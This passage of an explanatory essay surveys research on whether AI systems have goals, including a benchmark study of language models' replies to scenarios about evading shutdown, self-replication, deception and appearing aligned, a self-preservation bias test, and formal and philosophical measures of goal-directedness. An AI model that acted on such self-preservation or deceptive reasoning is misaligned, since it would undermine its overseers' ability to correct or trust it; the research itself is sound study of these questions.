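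Thorstad makes the same criticism of formal results such as Turner and colleagues' theorem. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), sets out five challenges to such results. In the junction example, for instance, the robot loses nothing and harms nobody by walking right to avoid shutdown, so the 3/4 figure does not show whether it would injure a person who stood in its way.

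Sharadin (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it means to promote a goal, and argues that we needn't be scared by arguments about instrumental convergence. These criticisms mainly challenge the arguments for convergence. Tarsney notes that Gallow and Thorstad find a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but do not claim to have shown that it won't happen.

### Tests on language models

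Some researchers have looked for convergent sub-goals in what language models write. *InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model replies in text, and another language model judges the replies. In the version described here, the judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour in question. The *instrumental rate* is the share of replies that score at least 0.5.

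Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used this benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes such replies more common. They studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved copies, or *checkpoints*, from several stages of training. After pretraining, the model learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers to problems such as mathematics and coding exercises.

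They gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The table shows seven of the checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Replies counted, out of 76 | Instrumental rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
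| RLVR, step 1,375 | 13 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate rose early and then fell below its starting level. Between SFT and the final release, 13 scenarios stopped producing a reply that counted and three started to. Alparslan and colleagues give two different p-values for this comparison, 0.015 and 0.009, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion weights, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% in the final release. They did not test the stages in between.

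By this measure, more reinforcement learning did not steadily increase convergent sub-goals. But as Alparslan and colleagues point out, training on mathematics and coding problems gives a model little direct incentive to gain resources or avoid shutdown. A model's answer to an equation normally has no effect on whether anyone switches it off. The fall is therefore weak evidence against Omohundro's or Bostrom's argument.

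The scoring is a more serious problem. Alparslan and colleagues used a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and report that the two judges agreed on 68.75% of replies on average. Agreement was lowest at step 200, where the rate peaked, and highest for the final release, at 88.2%. The researchers suggest that the final release's replies were easier to classify.

The same figures would also result if the second judge had scored every reply 0 at both checkpoints. GPT-4o counted 19 replies after SFT and nine for the final release, and the number of replies the judges disagreed on matched its count both times. The average difference between the judges' scores, 0.303 after SFT and 0.224 for the final release, also equals GPT-4o's average score at each checkpoint. If so, only GPT-4o's scores show the decline.

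The limit on reply length may also matter. OLMo-3-7B-Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the experiment stopped each reply at a length of 1,024. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer, the limit may have cut off more of their replies before the model proposed any action.

Some of the prompts are also close to being instructions for the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is told to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the model manages a project that has fallen behind, and is told that its boss may replace it and cares only about results. A model that suggests a secret plan or a misleading report may be following these cues. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful wording and two related features of the prompts together accounted for about 15%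 of the variation in scores. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise and fall, but this finding does not show where the model's ideas come from.

A reply to such a scenario is evidence that the model can produce a certain line of reasoning when prompted. It does not show that the model represents survival or resources as targets, or that it would take the same steps if it had the tools. A harmless reply also does not show that an agent would behave well during a long job. Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge that later training could have made the model less likely to write down such reasoning without removing the ability behind it.

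*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing another system with a better one but reject the same replacement when it is the one to be replaced. Because the facts would be the same in both cases, this would be better evidence of a bias than an alarming sentence from the model, though it would still only test what the model says it would decide.

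An experimenter could test for convergence in behaviour by giving one agent several unrelated jobs and the chance to acquire a resource, such as extra computing time, that would help with all of them. If the agent acquired the resource in every job, but stopped when the experimenter made it useless, that would be evidence of a shared sub-goal. If the agent continued, it might have learned to pursue the resource for its own sake, like the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests.

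## Defining and measuring whether a system has a goal

An agent that keeps acquiring computing time after more of it has stopped being useful seems to want computing time. To measure whether it has that goal, researchers need a definition of having a goal that some systems meet and others don't. Some definitions rely on behaviour alone, and others rely on signs of a goal inside the network.

### Any behaviour maximises something

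If a system has a goal whenever it maximises a utility function, then every system has a goal. This is called the *triviality problem*. Suppose the parcel robot spins on the spot until its battery runs out. It maximises a function that rewards exactly those actions, so it has a goal by this simple definition. The same is true of any fixed way of behaving.

*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes how Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this problem to criticise a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from *coherence arguments*, which hold that an agent, whatever it cares about, does best by giving outcomes consistent numerical values (utilities) and maximising the expected total. It concludes that advanced systems are likely to maximise expected utility and pursue their goals competently, which is dangerous if people want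 something else. Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that a system maximises one tells us nothing about what it will do.

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but points out that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. Whether a system is coherent also depends on what it actually prefers, which may differ from what an observer could imagine it prefers. In Grace's example, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes. It then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could suppose that the program likes exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it prefers its user to have money, and weighs that preference differently from one choice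 to the next, both the program and its developers have a reason to change how it chooses. Grace expects such changes to make systems less wasteful and therefore more effective at pursuing outcomes, and thinks they would rarely produce something like the spinning robot.

Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Grace also says that the coherence arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. The reply assumes that a system has preferences, so a definition can't use it to identify which systems have them. A useful definition still has to restrict which utility functions count.

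### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much ascribing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps with this prediction.

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, then moves left or right. The proposed goal is a utility function that gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

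To make predictions from this goal, the researchers need a model of a mouse that pursues cheese but may not be very good at it. For each success rate a mouse could have, they take the most random policy with that rate, so that the model assumes as little else as possible. *Entropy* is the standard measure of randomness, so they call their measure *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a single decision, it is

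MEG(π) = maxₘ E_π[ ln m(d | s) − ln(1/k) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, s is the position of the cheese, d is the mouse's move and k is the number of moves available. E_π is the average over what the mouse actually does. The model policy m gives a probability to each move. The formula takes the score of the model that best predicts the mouse and subtracts the score of a random guess. For several decisions, the measure adds the terms for each one.

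Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the difference is 0.19.

The result depends on which outcome the utility function is about, which MacDermott and colleagues call the *target*. The table adds a second possible target, the side where the mouse ends up, and gives the highest score that any utility function over that side achieves.

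| Mouse's behaviour | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for ending on a particular side |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Picks a side at random | 0 | 0 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, but only by luck, so it scores 0 for goal-directedness with respect to the cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, because the cheese explains its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark avoidance.

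MacDermott and colleagues avoid the triviality problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the target. This works only if the target doesn't record the actions in another form. If the target in the mouse example combines the position of the cheese with the side where the mouse ends up, every deterministic rule scores 0.69, since some utility function rewards exactly what that rule does. They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of target. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

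Scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable either. If the parcel robot has four possible moves at each of its 6 steps and only one best route, its highest possible score is 6 × ln 4, or about 8.3. This is twelve times the best mouse's score, but it doesn't mean the robot is twelve times as goal-directed, because a longer task gives it more chances to show that its success isn't due to luck.

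One of their theorems applies to sub-goals. If the robot's first two moves affect the delivery only through whether it ends up with the key, those moves must score at least as high for the key as for the delivery. In such a case, we can't tell from a high score for the key whether the robot wants the key as a means or for its own sake.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score fell towards 0, as it should. Calculating the score requires running other policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for large systems.

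### Ability and effort

A mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time may have a poor sense of smell or may not be trying very hard, and MEG gives the same score in both cases. Some definitions also combine ability with effort. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises its survey using a framework that defines goal-directed behaviour as an agent's *ability* to form, understand and achieve objectives.

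Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions and R* is the best performance possible with the model's abilities. The mouse's average utility is 0.6 if it gets the cheese 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. If a separate test shows that it can smell the right direction only 80% of the time, R* is also 0.6 and the mouse scores 1, which counts as full goal-directedness. If its sense of smell is perfect, R* is 1 and the mouse scores 0.6.

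The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height. It could measure each block as often as it liked, and repeated measurements helped because the readings were noisy. In another, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task also required the model to build those towers, while random errors changed some of its actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted it. The last task combined all these demands.

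To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues first tested each part of a task separately. For the two-block tower, they asked a model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks it judged tallest.

Most models performed worse than their separate abilities allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, did not, and built a poor tower. Two of OpenAI's models were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to work out which towers to build.

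Longer conversations can reduce a model's performance, so the researchers took the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it remained far below R*. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something stable about them. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the individual scores are mainly of historical interest.

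Low scores may have causes other than a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would compete with the goal in the prompt. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one that contains it.

The measure can't detect excessive effort. Suppose Mickey's broom could fill the cauldron with probability at most 0.9999, and random actions never fill it. A broom that stops after one pour succeeds with probability 0.99, so it scores 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.99, while a broom that carries on and floods the workshop scores 1.

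### Training classifiers to recognise goals

The measures so far require an observer to specify a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy looks like the result of pursuing some goal, without specifying which. They compare two ways of producing a policy. One picks a policy at random, and the other picks a reward function at random and finds a policy that is nearly the best for it. The score is

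G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

A classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy can estimate this ratio. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of policy. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies optimised for a reward stayed less often and tended to move to states with more exits. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' results on optimal policies and power. It also shows a weakness of the score, because a robot whose goal is to stay at its charging station would look less goal-directed than most.

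They also define a stricter version that looks for policies optimised for *sparse* rewards, which occur in only a few states. A system with sparse rewards often has to look many steps ahead. To imitate this in a language model, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. For some copies, every word or word piece in a text counted towards the loss, and for others only one or ten did. A classifier using the models' activations could distinguish these kinds of training, and still ranked them correctly when the models had trained on a different set of problems.

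The classifier evidently learned something that carried over, but what it learned may have nothing to do with goals. A model that learns to predict one word in a given text takes no actions that lead to that word, unlike a robot working towards a sparse reward. The classifier may therefore have detected how much of each text counted during training. Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary.

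### A language-model agent on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, combines tests of behaviour with probes. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B received a grid as text and chose one move at a time towards a marked square. The study used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with different numbers of walls.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

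Other grids closely resembled the parcel robot's building. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

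The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from its activations. A nonlinear probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of squares, and its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. When the researchers checked the model's non-optimal moves against the reconstructed map, 57.9% of them would have been optimal on that map.

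This suggests that the agent made many of its errors because its map was poor, while its goal stayed the same. But on a grid, two of the four directions are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also predicted the agent's behaviour better than the reconstructed map. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. The map did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes more moves count as correct.

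Another probe was used to predict the agent's next ten moves. Just before the model wrote its answer, the probe's prediction of the next move was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. The first five moves were easier to predict before the model began its written reasoning, but even then the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses.

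The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. For the part of the text that describes the grid, replacing every layer's activations is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The study therefore has good evidence that the model represents where the goal is, but much weaker evidence that the model uses the representations the probes found to choose its moves.

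### Is there anything objective to measure?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to both kinds of measure. Some of their objections vary the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that the behavioural definition makes every agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

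MEG already deals with this case. If nothing the mouse does affects its utility, all policies do equally well, and the most random one chooses actions uniformly at random. The model then predicts the mouse's behaviour no better than guessing, so MEG is 0 for every mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in this grid, so every mouse is equally goal-directed. This is true only in the sense that none of them provides any evidence of pursuing cheese.

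The same calculation gives 0 if a stone replaces the mouse, or if a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Everitt and colleagues' formula is undefined in these cases, because R* equals R₀ and the formula divides zero by zero.

A hungry mouse that searches every corner of an empty grid also gets a MEG of 0, although it may want cheese. An experimenter could test this by adding cheese to the grid. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean the goal is absent.

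The objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three may predict the same movements. MEG tends to give the narrowest description the highest score. Suppose the robot can enter any of four rooms, the manager accepts the parcel in room A or room B, and the robot always chooses A. The goal "A or B" gives this choice a probability of 1/2 and scores ln(1/2) − ln(1/4) = 0.69. The goal "A" gives it a probability of 1 and scores 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in their grid when they enlarged the area that counted as the goal.

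The engineer could lock room A. If the robot then went to B, the broader goal would be the better description. But no set of experiments can settle every finer distinction, such as whether the robot would deliver a different parcel or deliver at night. A score therefore applies only to a stated goal and the situations tested. Any general claim that rests on observations has the same limit, and some descriptions are still better than others.

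Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that can smell the cheese and respond to each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a mistake. To model such a mouse, an observer may have to model its beliefs about the other's beliefs, and the calculations quickly become too large. An observer can still calculate MEG by treating the second mouse as part of the environment, but only if that mouse behaves in a fixed way. If it adapts to the first, none of the measures described here offers a practical alternative. This is a serious gap, since language-model agents often work with people and other agents.

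They argue against probes on the grounds that different networks can pursue the same goal using different internal mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. That classifier did no better than chance. This is a good reason not to expect one probe to work on every network. But the experiment used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations, and sorting points into classes is not much like pursuing an outcome. The result also doesn't count against probes that researchers train and test on the same network, as in the work on Sokoban.

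Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese internally. A probe for "cheese" would fail, but MEG would give a high score for the goal of reaching cheese in any grid where cheese was the only yellow thing.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right that the formula doesn't determine whether to score the mouse on cheese or on sides. But once the target and the environment are fixed, anyone who does the calculation for the 80% mouse gets 0.19. Speed can also be measured, even though it has no value until someone specifies what it is relative to.

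They accept the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers make their assumptions clear. They propose running agents in realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have goals inside them. This would help with the two mice, because an observer could watch them interact without calculating what each believes about the other. But an observer who calls an agent persistent still has to say what it persists in doing, which means choosing a target.

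## What philosophers require of a goal

Philosophers ask what must be true of a system before the target a researcher chooses counts as the system's goal. A torpedo meets some of their requirements, but others may exclude everything that isn't alive. This section applies these requirements to a thermostat, the parcel robot and a language-model agent asked to fix a bug in a program.

### Feedback

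In the 1940s, purpose had a poor reputation in science because it seemed to require causes that come after their effects. A delivery at noon, for example, can't make a robot set off at eleven. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, avoided this problem by focusing on the error, the difference between a system's present state and the final state it is heading for. The error exists now, so it can control what the system does next. In *negative feedback*, signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it.

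A machine does not have a purpose just because its designer had one. People build clocks and guns for a purpose, but a clock's movement doesn't head towards any final condition, and a gun can fire at random as easily as at a target. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo that steers by signals from its target intrinsically purposeful, even though engineers decided what it would seek.

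They also pointed out that feedback can fail in the same way in machines and people. A machine that follows a moving light may overcorrect, swing further each time and miss. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, have a similar problem when they lift a glass of water to drink. Their hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

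On this account, a thermostat has a goal because the gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the boiler. The parcel robot has a goal if it uses its sensors to correct its route, but not if it plays back six stored moves. The language-model agent has a goal if it runs the program's tests, reads the failures and edits the code again.

The account is weak where a goal can't send signals. If someone has taken the key home, nothing in the building can guide the robot to it, but a robot that searches one drawer after another still seems to be looking for the key. The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 paper on several other grounds, including its definition of behaviour. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to "emphatically object" to nearly everything in it.

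### Interpretation

Dennett held that a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it helps us predict, understand or control what it does. He called this way of treating a system the *intentional stance*. MacDermott and colleagues turned his view into a formula.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts Dennett's test as the minimum for goal-directedness. A pocket calculator fails the test because it does not keep seeking or maintaining any state, so saying that it wants correct answers adds nothing to our predictions. A chess program can pass, since we sometimes understand its moves better by supposing that it wants to capture the opponent's queen.

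The thermostat only just passes because, although it maintains a temperature when someone opens a window, a one-line description of its switch predicts this as well as ascribing a goal does. Ascribing a goal to the parcel robot is more useful if the robot looks for a spare key when the first is missing. Ascribing one to the language-model agent is most useful, since nobody could predict which file it will open next by working through billions of weights.

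Dung suggests that the best way to predict the behaviour of large language models is to assume that their goal is to predict text accurately. This fits a model that has only been pretrained. When an agent is fixing a bug, the request in its prompt is usually a better guide to what it will do.

Dung holds, as Dennett does, that these goals do not exist only in the observer's mind, because the patterns in the behaviour are there whether or not anyone uses them. But the test does not distinguish a robot that stores the key as a target from one that only follows learned values to it.

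### Representation and unity of purpose

Some philosophers consider that difference crucial. *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) calls a system *outcome-directed* if its behaviour alone shows that it tends to produce some outcome. A system is *goal-directed* only if it has internal representations of the right kinds and uses them to choose its actions.

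Shea holds that an agent needs some *unity of purpose*, which means that it trades its goals off against one another in a fairly stable way. Accounts based on behaviour include this requirement automatically, because if a system kept undoing its own work, an observer would find no pattern in its behaviour and so could not ascribe a goal to it. Shea argues that accounts based on representations usually omit the requirement and need to add it, because a system could contain good representations of several goals and still act in a way that defeats all of them.

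Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants food but also wants to keep their friends' respect. The parcel robot could have a similar conflict between delivering the parcel and keeping its battery full. Suppose it gives delivery more weight when it is beside the charger, and charging more weight when it is two steps away. It walks towards the key, turns back, and repeats this all day. Each decision is correct given the robot's current weights, but it never delivers the parcel.

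Shea does not require perfect consistency, since people are often inconsistent too. Unity of purpose comes in degrees, and it is harder to achieve as a system's ways of choosing get more complex. Engineers who want to build agents would therefore have to design or train something that keeps the system's goals consistent.

Some systems described earlier have such a mechanism and others don't. In the Sokoban network, if two routes develop for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The program that tried to build Sussman's tower had no such protection, so it undid one sub-goal to achieve the next.

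A thermostat has only one setting, so nothing in it can conflict, but it is doubtful that the setting is the kind of representation a goal requires. A language-model agent has many possible sources of conflict, because its training may have rewarded finishing the job, pleasing human raters and satisfying a grader, and its prompt adds a user's request. If it follows the request at one step and tries to satisfy the grader at the next, it has less unity of purpose than its skill at each step suggests.

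### Learning from consequences

Another criterion is how a system came to take useful intermediate steps. According to Dung, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that planning requires sensitivity to instrumental value, which means the system must be able to treat an outcome as good because it leads to something else the system is after. Dung and Butlin add that this sensitivity contributes to agency only if the system learned it, because a system whose designer supplied all the connections between means and ends is too inflexible to count.

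Reinforcement learning can produce this sensitivity because it trains for total reward over time, as when the parcel robot learns to fetch the key. The robot doesn't need a stored target to do this.

*Supervised learning*, which trains a network on examples with correct answers, often gives it nothing of this kind to learn. In pretraining, for instance, the text already exists, so a language model's bad prediction of one word doesn't change the next word it has to predict. Reinforcement learning on long tasks changes this, because an agent that reads the error log first may be rewarded an hour later for a working program.

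But the two kinds of training differ less sharply than this suggests. A model that learns to imitate people's writing may also learn which early steps lead to which results, even though nothing rewarded it for the results. If the sensitivity only has to be learned, such a model could meet the requirement before any reinforcement learning.

The requirement also, oddly, treats a copy differently from the original. If an engineer copied the trained robot's weights into a second robot, the two would behave identically, but only the first would have learned to fetch the key. Dung's reason for requiring learning is flexibility, and if neither robot can learn any more, they are equally flexible. Their different histories then seem to matter less than what each can do.

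Planning is one of five dimensions in Dung's account of agency. *Autonomy* is the ability to act without someone's intervention and to rely on learning more than on what a designer built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. The three systems would have roughly these profiles:

| Dimension | Thermostat | Parcel robot | Language-model agent |
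|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Maintains one temperature | Reaches the destination from different starting points | Tries another way when an attempt fails |
| Autonomy | Runs unattended but learns nothing | Learned its behaviour in training | Waits for a prompt, then relies on what it has learned |
| Efficacy | Switches a boiler on and off | Moves a parcel | Acts through software tools |
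| Planning | None | Learned that the key leads to a delivery | Can learn which early steps help later |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

Dung doesn't add the dimensions together, so there may be no answer to which of two systems has more agency overall. Dung holds that a language model without tools lacks even minimal efficacy because it produces only text. Giving the same model tools raises its efficacy without changing its weights.

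Some reinforcement-learning systems choose what to do by using a model of what each action leads to, together with the value of each outcome. Dung and Butlin disagree about whether this is enough to act for reasons. Butlin argues that it is, because such a system acts on facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals. Dung counts this only as a high level of goal-directedness. Dung thinks a system also needs beliefs, and perhaps the ability to consider its reasons and approve or reject them, to act for reasons in the sense philosophers usually mean.

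A language-model agent can write a paragraph weighing its reasons and rejecting one of them. The paragraph would support Dung's more demanding description only if it affected what the agent did next. To test this, an experimenter would have to change the paragraph and see whether the agent's actions change too, as with written plans.

### Cochrane's argument about sub-goals

A system could meet all these requirements while working only for someone else, and Cochrane thinks it would then have no goals of its own. In Information Age, he begins with the view of the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano that every mental state is about something. He adds that we perceive and think in order to pick out some part of the world, so perceiving and thinking have goals too. On this view, whether an AI system has a mind depends on whether it has goals of its own.

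On this view, a thermostat regulates the temperature but does not have the goal of doing so, because people use it for their own aims. The same is true of an AI agent, however inventive it is. Cochrane calls its sub-goals "literally meaningless" apart from the aims people set, and compares them to moves in football. Running past a defender makes no sense without the aim of scoring, and scoring is only moving a ball across a line unless someone is playing football.

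The football example shows that a sub-goal depends on a further goal, which is true by definition for both people and robots. But it does not show that the further goal has to belong to a person. If the parcel robot has the goal of delivering the parcel, in any of the senses above, then "get the key" serves the robot's own goal.

"Meaningless" could also mean that nothing in the system stands for the key unless people's aims give it that meaning. The work on trained networks is evidence against this. In Kobayashi and colleagues' grid world, the internal adjustment for the blue place was about that place because of how the network used the adjustment. Similarly, if the manager cancelled the delivery but forgot to tell the robot, the robot would still fetch the key, and "it is getting the key to open the door" would still explain why.

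Cochrane's claim is hardest to defend for systems that learned the wrong goal. The agent Thorstad describes, which collected keys and ignored the chests, was not serving any aim that people had set. Cochrane could reply that its collecting was mere activity, because the keys didn't matter to anyone, including the agent. But this reply depends on the idea that a goal has to matter to whoever has it. That requirement would apply equally to the agent's final goal, so the claim about sub-goals adds nothing to it.

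### Where a goal comes from

The other part of Cochrane's argument is that people set the goals that ultimately drive an AI system. *Machine Intentions* reports a similar worry among sceptics about robots, who doubt that a mere artefact could ever act of its own accord, because its design fixes its purpose completely. But the premise is often false for a trained network, as the maze with red doors showed.

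Even if designers did fix a system's goal, that alone wouldn't make the goal someone else's. People get hunger from evolution and many of their other aims from parents and teachers. At a symposium in Montreal in May 2026, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, who are also products of biology and upbringing. By contrast, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that another speaker, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, accepted that AI agents interact and adapt but held that they don't direct themselves, because people assign their goals.

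A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family bakery may want very much to run it, and it would be strange to say that the goal is not hers because her parents planned it. So although designers have intentions and evolution does not, this difference doesn't seem to show that a designed system's goals are not its own.

Her ability to reconsider the goal seems more important. She can weigh it against her other aims, decide that it isn't worth the early mornings, and give it up. The parcel robot can't do this if delivery is its only aim. A language-model agent may be able to refuse a request because training gave it other priorities, but people also chose much of that training. If owning a goal depends on being able to revise it in light of other goals, then ownership comes in degrees, and some AI systems could have more of it than others.

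Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, grants that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but holds that people currently impose those purposes from outside. On Shea's account, living things have purposes of their own, which arise in nature together with goal-directed behaviour. The purposes of current AI systems do not arise this way, even when the systems start to pursue goals that people didn't intend.

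This suggests a reply to the comparison with evolution. If purposes begin with living things, evolution had no earlier purpose to impose on them. Parents do pass on their aims, but their child already has purposes, whereas a parcel robot has none until an engineer gives it one.

Shea's position is stronger than Cochrane's in two ways. It explains why an AI system can have a purpose, and sub-goals that serve that purpose, without the purpose being the system's own. Shea also doesn't treat a failure to follow instructions as a sign of independence. The agent that collected keys had a goal its designers did not want, but on Shea's account that goal was still not the agent's own.

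Shea also denies that a system must be made of living material to have its own purposes, and sees "tiny hints" that AI could come to have them. Shea thinks people have a choice, since developers could instead build ever more powerful tools while purposes continue to come only from living things.

### Caring and self-maintenance

Cochrane holds that real agents have goals because they care about things. For example, someone who is hungry at lunchtime goes to a bakery and buys a sandwich. Living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity arises from the processes that constantly rebuild their bodies and keep them alive. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) likewise holds that current mainstream AI systems can't truly care, because they are not alive.

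The astrophysicist Adam Frank uses similar terms in *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?* (2026), which describes every living thing as an autonomous agent that creates and maintains itself and makes its own goals. Frank borrows the neurobiologist Francisco Varela's distinction between a logic of control and a logic of autonomy. In the logic of control, we study a system from outside, as an engineer would, to learn what it is made of and how its parts interact. All the tests on the parcel robot use this approach.

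A requirement of self-maintenance may not exclude machines permanently, however. Sims (2022) complains that researchers measure AI with tasks that have no relevance for the system itself, and proposes *self-concern* instead, meaning a complex system's tendency to bring about states compatible with maintaining itself. Varela and Humberto Maturana called a system's continual production of itself *autopoiesis*. They wrote that a system's organisation specifies the relations between its components, but not what the components are made of. *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* concludes that a requirement of this kind need not rule out ordinary computers. The paper is about consciousness, but the same reasoning would apply to goals.

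The parcel robot's recharging resembles self-maintenance, but the robot recharges in order to deliver parcels. On Cochrane's account, an animal's other goals develop from its goal of staying alive. An engineer could look for this difference by offering the robot a delivery that would use its last charge and permanently disable it. A robot that recharged only to deliver parcels would accept if it had no later deliveries to make, while one that delivered parcels in order to stay powered would refuse.

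Some people would fail such a test, because they run into burning buildings to save their children. Cochrane's requirement must therefore be about where goals come from, and a goal that comes from self-maintenance can later conflict with self-maintenance. This makes the requirement harder to test, because nobody can tell from a single choice where a goal came from.

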